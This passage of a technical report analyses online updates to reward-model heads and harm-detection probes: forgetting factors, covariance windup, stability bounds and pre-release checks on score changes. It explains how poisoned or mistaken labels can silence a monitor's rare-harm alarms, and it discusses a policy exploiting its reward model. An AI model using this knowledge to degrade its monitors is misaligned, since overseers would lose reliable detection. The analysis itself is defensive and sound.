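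Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + σ′(wₜ₊₁·z) zzᵀ

This last step is the lookahead. With η = 1 and neither the lookahead nor the permitted set, the method would be the Newton recursion above.

The computation per comparison doesn't grow with the number of earlier comparisons, and the algorithm can discard each one after use. Refitting at round t takes time on the order of t log t and requires storing all t comparisons. The computation for the exact update still grows with the square of the number of features, as in RLS.

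### What the regret bound guarantees

The main theorem for deployment concerns a system that shows a user two answers to each prompt and learns from the user's choice. Its regret is the reward of the best possible answer minus the average reward of the two it showed, summed over T rounds. With high probability, the regret is at most on the order of

d√(κT)

ignoring logarithmic factors. The number κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over all permitted weights and pairs of answers, so it is large when some preferences are nearly certain. An earlier bound grew with κ instead of √κ. Li and colleagues measured κ at about 172 during training, which makes the new bound roughly 13 times smaller. A κ of 172 corresponds to a reward gap of about 5.1, where the model predicts the preferred answer with 99.4% confidence. In the worst case, κ grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. *Avoiding exp(R)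 scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* criticises existing online methods for this and proposes an algorithm whose data needs grow only polynomially.

The proof assumes that the true reward is linear in known, fixed features, that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that the features and true weights have bounded length. A labelling team that misreads the policy violates the second assumption, since its choices follow some other reward. The guarantee also covers only the head's distance from the true weights. Rollback and audit depend on how close the head is to the one that a full refit would produce, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

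For a head of realistic size, the bound gives little information about actual performance. With 4,096 features and κ at 172, the bound on average regret per round, d√(κ/T) without constants and logarithms, falls below 1 only after about 2.9 billion comparisons. If features and weights have length at most 1, the theorem also sets the penalty γ at about 1.1 million, while each comparison can add at most 1 to the Hessian in any direction. The result is better read as a description of how regret grows with T and κ.

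### What the experiments ran

For language models, Li and colleagues simplified most of the exact method. They approximated H̃⁻¹g with three steps of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only Hessian-vector products. They used the curvature of the current loss plus a damping term, a single number that rises on a schedule to 0.8, instead of storing the accumulated Hessian. They also skipped the projection onto permitted weights.

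The damping term slows updates equally in all directions, so the algorithm no longer keeps a record of which directions the old comparisons covered. RLS uses that record to protect well-supported weights, and keeping it would have been feasible for the 4,096-feature heads in the main experiments. Dropping the record makes more sense when updating a whole network. Li and colleagues also tried this on a model with 1 billion parameters, with results comparable to those of ordinary training.

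The main experiments trained only the last layer, on features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the answers. With 30,000 random comparisons, the one-pass method reached a lower loss and higher accuracy than SGD on the standard loss. In another test, each method could use only 6,400 comparisons, drawn at random or selected to be informative.

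| Model and comparisons | Accuracy, SGD (%) | Accuracy, one-pass (%) | Time, SGD (s) | Time, one-pass (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random | 69.51 | 68.97 | 4,876 | 1,456 |
| Llama, selected | 69.82 | 70.43 | 4,982 | 1,489 |
| Qwen, random | 67.36 | 66.80 | 4,653 | 1,312 |
| Qwen, selected | 67.25 | 67.11 | 4,701 | 1,325 |

The reported uncertainties are between 0.3 and 0.6 points, so the accuracies are about equal. The one-pass method was more than three times as fast. When Li and colleagues combined each method with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the one-pass method was still faster, but by a smaller margin.

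They also simulated deployment by feeding in the data in 20 chunks and, after each chunk, updating both the reward model and the model it trained. The one-pass method was again competitive with the standard one.

None of these tests included a refit to convergence on stored features. With 6,400 comparisons and 4,096 features, one Newton step on the full data takes about 130 billion multiplications, so a complete refit would probably take seconds once the features are computed. The experiments show that the one-pass method is a faster alternative to SGD, but they leave open whether a developer who can store features should prefer it to a full refit.

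Of the three tests, the method still fully passes the prediction test because the features are frozen. The developer can restore an earlier version if they saved the accumulated Hessian (or the position in the damping schedule) along with the weights. To remove one batch exactly, the developer has to replay every later comparison, which requires data that the method was designed to discard. An audit requires the same replay, in the original order and with the original settings.

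### The real-time aligned reward model

A reward model can also become outdated while being used for training, as the model being trained (the policy) gradually finds answers that score well without being good. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in which the reward model had learned to favour apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed.

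Their method, R2M, updates the reward model after every round of policy training. It freezes the reward model's language model and trains the reward head, along with a new cross-attention module that blends the policy's internal states for an answer into the head's input features. With the sizes used for Llama, the module has about 34 million weights, compared with about 4,000 in the head. R2M is therefore lightweight compared with retraining the whole reward model, but it trains far more weights than a head-only update.

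The update needs no new human labels. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers (eight in the dialogue experiments), and the reward model's own highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the preferred and rejected ones. Gradient steps then minimise

0.7 × Bradley-Terry loss + 0.3 × group entropy

To compute the entropy term, the method standardises the scores within the group, converts them into probabilities that sum to 1, and measures how evenly these are spread. Huang and colleagues added the term because the scores within a group tend to become nearly identical late in training. It favours a group in which one answer stands out from the rest. They describe it as enlarging the gaps between scores, but because the scores are standardised, multiplying every gap by ten would leave the term unchanged.

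The table compares R2M with a frozen reward model and with a baseline that updates only the head. All three use the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO. The dialogue figures are win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted for answer length, and the summarisation figures are win rates judged by GPT-4.

| Reward model during training | Dialogue, Llama (%) | Dialogue, Qwen (%) | Summarisation (%) |
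|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4 | 21.9 | 75.3 |
| Head updated | 31.0 | 23.2 | 66.9 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 24.8 | 81.6 |

The head-only baseline is closest to the updates discussed so far. It helped a little on dialogue but lowered the summarisation result by 8.4 points. Huang and colleagues attribute its limited gains to labels that come from the reward model's own scores. Such labels can't correct the reward model when it ranks a bad answer first. The result is stronger evidence against self-generated labels than against updating the head, since no version of the experiment gave the head new human labels.

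R2M builds its labels in much the same way, but its scores also use the policy's internal states. These states appear to matter, because replacing them with noise lowered the Llama dialogue result to 25.4%, below the result with the frozen reward model. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on 1,024 held-out preference pairs from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy.

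All three tests take more work with R2M. The features that reach the head depend on the policy, which changes at every step, so features stored last week don't predict today's scores. The blend between old and new features also follows a schedule, so a score can change even when no weight does. To restore an earlier scoring function, the developer needs the matching policy and the position in the schedule as well as the reward model's weights. To remove the influence of one batch or check the final weights independently, the developer would have to rerun the joint training of both models from that point.

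## Discounting old labels without losing stability

The updates described so far give old and new labels equal weight. As labels accumulate, each new one changes the head less, so the head adapts slowly when the relationship between features and labels changes.

Suppose a probe has one feature, which is 1 for a certain type of conversation, and 10,000 labels have marked that type as harmful. P is then about 1/10,000. The first harmless label for that type moves the score by about 1/10,000 of the error, and the score takes another 10,000 such labels to fall to 0.5. More generally, Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020) prove in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* that P shrinks to zero if the data keep covering every direction. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) gives a similar example for a close relative of RLS. If the labels are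 −1 for the first half of a run and +1 for the second, the method's excess error grows in proportion to the length of the run.

A developer who knows which old labels a new policy has changed can correct them in G and get the right head immediately. Discounting is for unannounced changes, such as attackers gradually rewording their requests or a labelling team's standards slipping over several months.

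### The forgetting factor

A forgetting factor λ, slightly below 1, multiplies the weight of all earlier data whenever a new label arrives. After n labels, the head minimises

J(w) = Σ λⁿ⁻ⁱ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λⁿγ‖w‖²

The newest label has a weight of 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. The totals become S′ = λS + xxᵀ and G′ = λG + xy. The penalty γ shrinks by the same factor at every step, which causes trouble later. The recursive update is now

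k = Px / (λ + xᵀPx)

w′ = w + k(y − w·x)

P′ = (P − kxᵀP) / λ

Setting λ to 1 gives plain RLS. Dividing by λ enlarges P slightly at each step, which offsets the shrinkage caused by the new label. In the one-feature example with λ = 0.99, P settles at 0.01, so each new label moves the score by 1% of the error no matter how long the probe has been running. After the labels reverse, the score falls to 0.5 in 69 steps and to 0.05 in about 300.

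The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − λ), which engineers use as a measure of memory length. For λ = 0.99, the memory length is 100 labels, and a label's weight halves every 69 steps. The cutoff is gradual, since labels more than 100 steps old still carry 37% of the total weight.

A head with a shorter memory follows changes faster but averages out less noise. In the one-feature example, if the correct weight drifts by δ per label, a head with λ = 0.99 ends up 99δ behind. If the labels have independent noise with standard deviation σ, the head's weight keeps fluctuating with standard deviation 0.07σ, whereas without forgetting the fluctuation would die out. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a discounted covariance estimate and reports safe results with λ between 0.97 and 0.99. For RLS,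 Goel and colleagues say that engineers usually find a value between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error, and that performance is often extremely sensitive to the choice.

### Persistent excitation

Because forgetting removes information in every direction, new data have to replace it in every direction. The formal condition is called persistent excitation. A sequence of feature vectors satisfies it if there are a window length N and a number c > 0 such that, for every starting point j,

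Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ ⪰ cI, summed over i from j to j + N − 1

The symbol ⪰ means that the left side minus the right side has no negative eigenvalues, so for any unit vector v, the squared components (v·x)² add up to at least c within every window.

In the earlier toy probe, label A has features (1, 0) and label B has features (1, 1). If A and B alternate, any two consecutive labels contribute [[2, 1], [1, 1]] to S. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is 0.38, so the condition holds with N = 2 and c = 0.38. If only A arrives, the second feature is always 0 and the condition fails for every N.

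When the condition holds and the features have limited length, P stays between two positive limits. Goel and colleagues show that, without noise, the weight error then shrinks geometrically, at a rate of λⁿ. Without forgetting, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

The condition is hard to meet for a head with many weights. Each label covers one direction, so a head with 4,096 features needs a window of at least 4,096 labels. At λ = 0.99, the oldest label in that window has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁸, too small to register next to a new label in double-precision arithmetic. At λ = 0.9999, its weight is still 0.66. The usual range for λ comes from control problems, which often have only a few unknowns. For a head of this size, the memory length should be well above the number of features. The developer can also discount by the day instead of by the label, and then λ = 0.99 gives a half-life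 of 69 days.

### Windup

If no data point has a component along some direction, each step divides P by λ in that direction. After n labels, P has grown there by a factor of λ⁻ⁿ, which is about 23,000 for λ = 0.99 and n = 1,000. Engineers call this growth covariance windup.

Suppose one feature is 1 for requests for help sabotaging a water treatment plant, which are rare, and 0 for all other requests. A batch arrives with nine of these requests, all correctly labelled as harmful. With γ = 1 and no other active features, the weight is then 9/10 and P is 1/10. After 1,000 labels on other kinds of request, the weight is still 0.9, but forgetting has raised P to about 2,300. If the next sabotage request is wrongly labelled as harmless, the weight drops to 0.0004. Without forgetting, it would drop to 0.82.

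Labels have the most influence where the developer has the least recent evidence to check them against, which is a poor property for a monitor of rare harms. An attacker who can get a single label into the pool, perhaps by appealing a flag, would also have far more influence in a direction with few recent labels than in a well-covered one.

Testing the monitor on recent traffic may not reveal the problem. Goel and colleagues prove that, without noise, the prediction error on incoming data goes to zero whether or not the data are persistently exciting. In one of their examples, the error went to zero while the weights settled at wrong values. They suggest detecting the problem by tracking the condition number of P, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, which grows without limit when some directions get no data.

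Real activations usually have at least a small component in any given direction, but this doesn't help much. If every unrelated conversation has a random component of +0.01 or −0.01 in the sabotage direction, P levels off at about 100, and the next sabotage label still moves the weight 99% of the way to fitting that label. Until then, the head fits the weight to these tiny components. If the labels have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so it in effect reflects noise instead of the nine real examples.

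Rounding errors make this worse. Goel and colleagues ran RLS with λ = 0.999 on a simulated system with ten unknown weights, where the input covered only six directions. P became so badly scaled that the arithmetic failed and the weights diverged, even though the data contained no noise.

### Remedies and their costs

The table applies several remedies to the nine-label example, with λ = 0.99 and 1,000 unrelated labels in between.

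| Method | Weight after the gap | P after the gap | Weight after one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Exponential forgetting | 0.9 | 2,316 | 0.0004 |
| Exponential resetting | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Discounted S and G, fixed penalty | 0.0004 | 1.0 | 0.0002 |
| Directional forgetting | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

**Variable-rate forgetting** is not in the table because its result depends on the rule for choosing λ. Typically λ rises towards 1 when little new information is arriving. Lai and Bernstein (2024) point out in *SIFt-RLS* that this helps in quiet periods but not when the data cover some directions well and others badly. A monitor's data usually have this uneven coverage. Labels for common attacks arrive every day, so λ stays below 1 and P keeps growing in the rare directions.

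**Resetting** limits how large P can get. The crudest version replaces P with a chosen matrix whenever some criterion is met. Exponential resetting does it gradually. With R = P⁻¹, the update is

R′ = λR + (1 − λ)R∞ + xxᵀ

When a direction receives no data, R moves towards R∞ instead of zero. The table uses R∞ = I, so P levels off at 1, and a wrong label halves the weight instead of erasing it.

*A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (Shin and Lee, 2020) proposes adding δI to R at every step, which is the same update with R∞ = δI/(1 − λ). Shin and Lee tested it by estimating six unknown weights for a simulated aircraft whose wings rock from side to side. The true weights changed at 50 seconds, and noise began at 60 seconds, when the aircraft's motion had died down. Ordinary exponential forgetting adapted quickly to the change but diverged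 once the noise began. Shin and Lee's version adapted about as fast and stayed stable. Two directional methods also stayed stable but had not converged before the noise began.

This remedy takes more computation. Adding δI changes R in every direction, so the Sherman-Morrison shortcut no longer applies and each update needs a full matrix inversion. The extra work matters little for a developer who recalculates the head once a day from S and G.

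**Discounting S and G with a fixed penalty** means multiplying both totals by λ but adding the same γI every time. A developer might naturally do this after following the earlier advice to keep the totals and solve again. R then follows the exponential-resetting formula, with R∞ = γI, so P can't wind up. But because G fades and the penalty doesn't, the weight for sabotage falls to half its value after 239 unrelated labels and to almost nothing after 1,000. The monitor stops detecting this rare harm even though all the labels it received were correct.

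Chiuso, Dörfler and Moffat (2026), in *Forgetting While Remembering, an Invariant Online Data-Driven Predictive Control Formulation*, deliberately build the same behaviour into a Kalman filter. Their filter discounts old data but keeps its prior, the initial assumption about the weights, at full strength. Every step pulls the weights towards the prior mean, and new data pull them back. This makes sense for a controller whose prior encodes something true about the system, such as stability. But for a monitor, a prior mean of zero amounts to assuming that unfamiliar requests are harmless. Chiuso and colleagues note that other prior means work too, so a developer could use the penalty γ‖w − w₀‖² to pull the weights towards those of a trusted earlier head, w₀, instead of towards zero. The weight in the example would then stay at 0.9.

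A more direct solution is to exempt some labels from discounting. If S₀ and G₀ are permanent totals for a curated set of rare harms, the head is

w = (S + S₀ + γI)⁻¹(G + G₀)

and only S and G fade. With the nine examples in the permanent set, the result is the same as without forgetting, while common directions still adapt. Someone has to decide which labels never expire, and correct them by hand if the policy changes. For a head that the developer recalculates from totals, this is probably the best of these options, because it takes one extra matrix and leaves a clear list of the protected examples.

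**Directional forgetting** discounts old information only where new information arrives. For a single label, Lai and Bernstein's method splits R into the part

Rxxᵀ R / (xᵀRx)

and the remainder. It multiplies only the first part by λ, then adds xxᵀ. They prove that P stays within explicit limits even without persistent excitation. The one-label version dates from 2000. Shin and Lee could prove only that its error stays bounded, even with persistent excitation, but Lai and Bernstein's later proof shows that the error shrinks exponentially in that case.

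Directional forgetting also has drawbacks. If the meaning of a rare request changes and no new labels arrive, the old labels keep their full influence indefinitely. Lai and Bernstein's method also ignores feature components below a threshold that the developer has to set. And because the amount that each step discounts depends on everything before it, the head no longer solves a least-squares problem with a simple weight for each label. Checking or undoing an update therefore means replaying the sequence of updates.

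**Variable-direction forgetting**, from Goel and colleagues, decomposes R into its main directions at each step and discounts a direction only if the new features' component along it exceeds a threshold. In their ten-weight example, P and the weights stayed bounded, but the weights didn't converge to their true values. Because of the decomposition, each update takes about as much computation as solving the whole ridge equation again.

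A gradient rule with a constant step size avoids windup because it has no P. It doesn't change weights in directions without data, and after a gap of any length the next label has the same influence as before. With a step size of 0.1, a wrong label would lower the sabotage weight from 0.9 to 0.81. In the one-feature example from the start of this section, a step size of 0.01 gives the same updates as λ = 0.99 once P has settled. *Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters* (2025) uses such a gradient rule for a controller, partly because a forgetting factor would need tuning to the speed of change. As described earlier, the gradient rule learns slowly in directions where the features are small. When labels go out of date, the closed-form update adapts faster in those directions but needs a safeguard against windup.

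### What the stability theorems require

Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares*, bring plain RLS and nine variants under one update:

P′⁻¹ = P⁻¹ − F + xxᵀ

w′ = w + P′x(y − w·x)

The matrix F specifies what to forget. It is zero for plain RLS and (1 − λ)P⁻¹ for exponential forgetting. Their theorems use four conditions, which have to hold from some step onwards:

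- A1: F has no negative eigenvalues, so forgetting never adds information.
- A2: (P⁻¹ − F)⁻¹ ⪯ bI for some finite b. Even after forgetting, and before the new label, P stays below a ceiling.
- A3: P ⪰ aI for some a > 0, so the head never stops adapting.
- A4: the features are persistently exciting, and their squared length never exceeds some number C.

The first theorem assumes that every label equals w*·x exactly, for fixed true weights w*.

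| Conditions | Guarantee | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Lyapunov stability | A head that starts close enough to w* stays close |
| A1, A2, A3 | Uniform Lyapunov stability | The same, with one definition of "close enough" for every starting time |
| A1, A2, A4 | Global asymptotic stability | The error goes to zero from any starting point |
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | Global uniform exponential stability | The error also shrinks at a geometric rate |

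Plain RLS satisfies A1 and A2. With persistent excitation its error goes to zero, but P does too, so A3 fails and the rate isn't geometric. Exponential forgetting satisfies A1. It also satisfies A3 if the features have limited length, but it needs persistent excitation to satisfy A2. If the data stop covering some direction, it loses even the weakest guarantee in the table. Exponential resetting and Lai and Bernstein's directional method satisfy A1 to A3 by design, given suitable starting values and features of limited length. The theorem doesn't cover discounted totals with a fixed penalty, because the penalty adds a term to the weight update that pulls the weights towards zero.

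None of these methods can learn the right weight in a direction that has no data. The theorem guarantees only that an error there stays small if it starts small.

The second theorem allows for drift and noise. Suppose the true weights move by at most δ per step and never exceed length W. Suppose also that the label noise is at most u and that the feature noise, the gap between the recorded features and the ones that determine the label, has length at most ν. If A1 to A4 hold as well, the error eventually falls below

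ε = M[δ + b√C(νW + u)]

and stays there. The multiplier M depends on how well the data cover the feature space:

M = max(1, 1/√a) · N · (Δ + √(Δ + Δ²))

Δ = (N/(ac))(1 + bC)[1 + ½(N − 1)(bC)²] − 1

The theorem guarantees that the error stays finite, but the bound is far too loose to use as a safety margin. With one feature that always equals 1, λ = 0.99 and label noise of at most 0.1, M is about 2,000 and the bound is about 2. The head in this case is a weighted average of the labels, so its error can't exceed 0.1 once the starting value has faded. With 4,096 features that are active one at a time in strict rotation, λ = 0.9999 and the same noise, the bound is about 7 billion, while a direct calculation gives a largest possible error of 6.4. Lai and Bernstein expect that analysing a single method could give tighter bounds.

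### From weight error to missed harms

Even with a tight bound on the error in the weights, we would know little about how many attacks a monitor misses, because two heads with equally large errors can miss very different numbers. An error of length 0.1 can change the score of a feature vector of length 10 by as much as 1, which is the whole distance between harmless and harmful. An error of the same length at right angles to the feature vector leaves the score unchanged.

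The noise bound u also has to cover the worst label, so a single harmful conversation marked as harmless requires u to be about 1. The theorem gives the same guarantee whether 1% or 40% of the labels are wrong.

A further difficulty is the assumption of a true linear rule. Labels of 0 and 1 rarely follow one exactly, and counting the mismatch as noise makes u larger still. Research on online regression avoids this assumption by comparing the method's total loss with that of any sequence of linear heads, chosen with hindsight. The difference is called dynamic regret. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction* (2026) gives a combined method whose dynamic regret over T labels is at most on the order of

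d log T + √(dTV)

where V measures how much the comparison heads move. With 4,096 features and 100,000 labels, the first term alone is about 47,000, leaving out constants. Giving every conversation a score of 0.5 would cost only 12,500 under the same loss, half the squared error. For a head of this size, the guarantee only becomes informative with several hundred thousand labels or more. It also covers total loss, so a method could satisfy it while getting every example of a very rare harm wrong.

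### Noise in the features

Noise in the labels averages out as data accumulate, but noise in the features leaves a lasting bias. Suppose the label depends on a feature with variance σx², and the developer records it with independent noise of variance σu². According to *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025), least squares then multiplies the true weight by

σx² / (σx² + σu²)

With σx² = 1 and σu² = 0.25, a true weight of 1 becomes 0.8. Over n examples, the noise adds about nσu² to S but nothing to G on average. It acts like a ridge penalty that grows with n, so more labels don't remove the shrinkage. If features are correlated, noise in one also distorts the weights of the others.

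*Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (2023) shows that regularised least squares with noisy features can lead to bad decisions in a system that learns as it acts. Discounting old labels doesn't help, because it discounts the signal and the noise alike. *Error-In-Variables Methods for Efficient System Identification with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2025) adapts two standard corrections. Bias compensation subtracts an estimate of the noise's contribution from the totals. The instrumental-variable method uses a second variable related to the true features but not to their noise.

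An oversight head usually doesn't need either correction. A control engineer wants the true weights because they describe a physical system, but a monitor only has to predict labels from the features it will receive. If those features are as noisy in deployment as in training, the biased weight of 0.8 predicts best. The bias does harm when the noise differs, for instance if the developer stored the training features at low precision but the live probe reads them at full precision. An input with a true feature value of 1 would then score 0.8 instead of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 would miss it. Updating the overseen model can create a larger mismatch between training and deployment.

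### When the policy chooses the data

The theorems take the sequence of features as given. This is a rough approximation for a probe that monitors outside users, since attackers adapt to what gets through. It is clearly wrong for a reward head, because the policy learns to produce answers that the head scores highly, and the next features are computed from those answers.

Control engineers have met a similar problem in adaptive controllers, which estimate a system's behaviour while steering it. When the controller works well, the system settles and its signals carry little new information. The estimates can then drift until the controller becomes unstable, and the resulting swings provide the data that correct them, a cycle called bursting. Goel and colleagues say persistent excitation prevents bursting, and Chiuso and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on recent data can cause it.

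A reward head with forgetting could go through the same cycle. In the earlier example, a reward model had learned to favour apologies. Suppose labellers mark apologetic answers down, so the head learns a negative weight for apologies and the policy stops producing them. New labels then contain no apologies. With discounted totals and a fixed penalty, the negative weight fades towards zero, and the policy may start apologising again. With plain exponential forgetting, the weight stays but P keeps growing, so one careless label could reverse the weight.

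No published experiment appears to have tested this in a reward head. The mechanism follows from the update formulas, but how often it would occur depends on how much the policy still explores and how quickly new labels arrive. A developer can reduce the risk by putting labelled examples of each known exploit into the permanent totals S₀ and G₀, so that the evidence against an exploit doesn't fade after the policy stops using it.

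## Predicting which scores will change before release

Before releasing an updated head, a developer needs to know which existing scores will change and by how much. If the features are frozen and the head is fitted with squared error, the developer can calculate the exact change in any score with one line of algebra.

### The change in one score

Without forgetting, recursive least squares (RLS) changes the weights by ke, where k is the gain and e = y − xᵀw is the new label's error. The score of any input with features q therefore changes by

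Δ(q) = qᵀPx · (y − xᵀw) / (1 + xᵀPx)

P is the covariance matrix before the label arrives. The factor qᵀPx measures how closely q is related to the new example x, giving less weight to directions that earlier data already determine well. With a forgetting factor λ, the 1 in the denominator becomes λ.

The change also has a simple upper limit. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives |qᵀPx| ≤ √(qᵀPq) · √(xᵀPx). If t = √(xᵀPx), then

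|Δ(q)| ≤ √(qᵀPq) · |e| · t/(1 + t²)

Since (1 − t)² can't be negative, 2t is at most 1 + t², so the last factor is at most ½:

|Δ(q)| ≤ ½ √(qᵀPq) · |e|

This bound doesn't depend on the new example's features x, so the developer can compute √(qᵀPq) for a stored case before knowing which label will arrive. Suppose a known attack has a score of 0.9, the threshold is 0.5 and √(qᵀPq) is 0.2. A single label with an error of 1 can lower the score by at most 0.1, so the score stays above the threshold.

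The same bound holds for a batch if √(Σeᵢ²) replaces |e|, with every error measured under the old head. Forty labels, each with an error of 1, could lower the attack's score by up to 0.63, which is enough to hide the attack.

### A third label

After labels A and B, the toy probe had w = (0.4, −0.2) and P = [[0.4, −0.2], [−0.2, 0.6]]. Label C marks a conversation as harmful although it contains evidence of an authorised test and no exploit code, so x = (0, 1) and y = 1. The authorisation may have been forged, or the labeller may have made a mistake.

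The current score is −0.2, so e = 1.2. Px is (−0.2, 0.6) and xᵀPx is 0.6, so the gain is (−0.125, 0.375) and the updated head is (0.25, 0.25). Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.3.

| Conversation | Features | Old score | New score | Change | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation only | (0, 1) | −0.20 | 0.25 | +0.45 | None before or after |
| Attack | (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.15 | Lost |
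| Authorised test with exploit code | (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 | New, and false |

The attack's score falls even though label C contained no exploit code. Label B marked the combination of both features as harmless, so when the weight on authorisation rises, the weight on exploit code has to fall to keep the combined score low. The upper bound on the change is 0.46 for the first conversation, close to the actual 0.45, and 0.38 for the attack, well above the actual 0.15.

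Label C causes one missed attack and one false alarm, and the probe still doesn't flag the conversation it labels. Resetting the threshold wouldn't help, because the authorised test now scores higher than the attack.

### A release check

For a real head, the developer computes the candidate weights, chooses a threshold and uses stored features to calculate how much the score of each case in the archive would change. The developer can then list every case that would cross the threshold, separating lost alarms from new ones. If the threshold changes too, the developer should compare old scores with the old threshold and new scores with the new one.

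For each case on the list, the developer can also find the labels that moved it. If P′ is the covariance matrix after the whole batch and eᵢ is each label's error under the old head, the change in q's score is

Δ(q) = Σ qᵀP′xᵢ · eᵢ

Each term is one label's contribution, and the terms sum to the full change. Leaving a label out would also change P′, so the effect of doing so doesn't equal that label's term.

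The list can only include cases whose features the developer has. A monitor that scores every token needs the features of every token, which take up about 33 MB for a conversation of 2,000 tokens with 4,096 features each, so its developer may have to check a sample of conversations instead of the whole archive.

The second part of the check looks at the labels themselves. A label's leverage is

h = xᵀPx / (1 + xᵀPx)

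Leverage is the share of the gap between score and label that the update closes. Label C had a leverage of 0.375, so the update closed 0.45 of its 1.2 gap. In any ridge fit, the leverages of all the labels add up to at most the number of features, so with 4,096 features and 100,000 labels, the average is at most 0.041. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to inspect any example whose leverage is more than two or three times the average.

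A wrong label with high leverage is hard to find later, because the updated head's score nearly matches it. At h = 0.95, an error of 1 before the update shrinks to 0.05 after it. High leverage doesn't mean a label is wrong, though, since the first correctly labelled example of a new attack will also have high leverage.

Repeated mistakes can also make each other harder to detect. If forty identical examples arrive in a direction with no earlier data, each has a below-average leverage of about 0.025 when the developer computes it with the P from after the batch. Each has a leverage close to 1 when the developer uses the P from before the batch, if the penalty is small, so the developer should use the older P.

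### Gradient steps on a head

Gradient training of a head is just as predictable. One step of size η on half the squared error changes the score of q by

Δ(q) = η (y − w·x)(q·x)

For logistic loss, the sigmoid of w·x replaces w·x. The formula has the same form as the RLS version, but with the dot product qᵀx in place of qᵀPx. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) works through an idealised case in which different contexts have orthogonal features, so the first step on one context leaves the outputs for all the others unchanged.

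A single step on label C, with a step size of 0.5, would move the toy probe to (0.4, 0.4). The attack would keep its score of 0.4 because it shares no active feature with label C. But the authorised test would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 because the step doesn't use label B.

The release check still works after many gradient steps, since it needs only the old and new heads. The closed form also provides a bound that holds before the label is known and a measure of leverage computed from matrices the developer already has.

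### Estimating the effect on a whole network

When training changes the whole network, the score depends on all its weights θ. A gradient step on example x changes them by ηe∇s(x), where ∇s(x) lists how much the score of x would respond to a tiny change in each weight. To first order, the score of another input q changes by

Δs(q) ≈ η e K(q, x), where K(q, x) = ∇s(q)·∇s(x)

K is the empirical neural tangent kernel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to an infinitesimal weight update. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the version for language models, which it credits to Ren and Sutherland. That version has an error term that grows with the square of the step size. For a linear head on frozen features, ∇s(x) equals φ(x), so K never changes and the estimate is exact.

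The kernel can take a lot of computation. *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) notes that stored features are enough if only a language model's output layer changes. If more of the model changes, the kernel needs a separate backward pass for every output position and vocabulary entry. For a monitor or reward model, which has one output, the kernel needs only one backward pass per case, but each gradient has as many entries as there are trainable weights. Once a candidate network exists, running it on the case takes less computation and gives the exact score. The kernel is therefore mainly useful before training, for instance to decide which labels to recheck.

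Even then, its accuracy declines as training goes on. In a two-layer network s(x) = abx with a = b = 0.5, the score of x = 1 is 0.25 and K(1, 1) = a² + b² = 0.5. Once training has raised the score to 1, both weights are 1 and K is 2, so the same small step moves the score four times as far as the original kernel would predict. In a large network, millions of gradients change in this way, each step's error carries over into the next, and the order of the batches affects the path the weights take.

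Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, bound the gap between a fine-tuned network and its first-order approximation. The bound grows with training time and relies on a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Without the penalty, the divergence between the probabilities from the real and approximate models was 0.54. Comparing a prediction of 100% with one of 50% gives a divergence of 0.69. The strongest penalty lowered the divergence between the models to 0.32, but also lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 89.3%.

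The usual losses for monitors and reward models make a fixed kernel harder to justify. In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved that under cross-entropy, the general form of logistic loss, the kernel of any finite-width network moves away from its fixed limit if training continues indefinitely. Under squared error, the kernel of a wide enough network stays close to that limit throughout training. The cross-entropy proof assumes indefinite training, but developers usually stop much sooner. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. A fixed kernel may therefore still help rank cases by how much their scores will change, even when its estimates of the size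 of those changes are wrong.

Su and Zhang (2026) ran the most direct test in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* They fine-tuned small adapters on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and tracked whether the models still answered certain factual questions correctly. For each fact, they measured the margin between the log-probabilities of the right answer and the most likely alternative. A first-order model predicted how small weight changes would move these margins, and at the lowest learning rate its predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.974 to 0.998.

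Five forecasts of forgetting based on this approximation failed, although most runs lasted only 40 steps. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which Su and Zhang had validated their predictions. The approximation also depended on plain SGD. With the Adam optimiser, responses stopped being proportional to the weight change after about ten steps.

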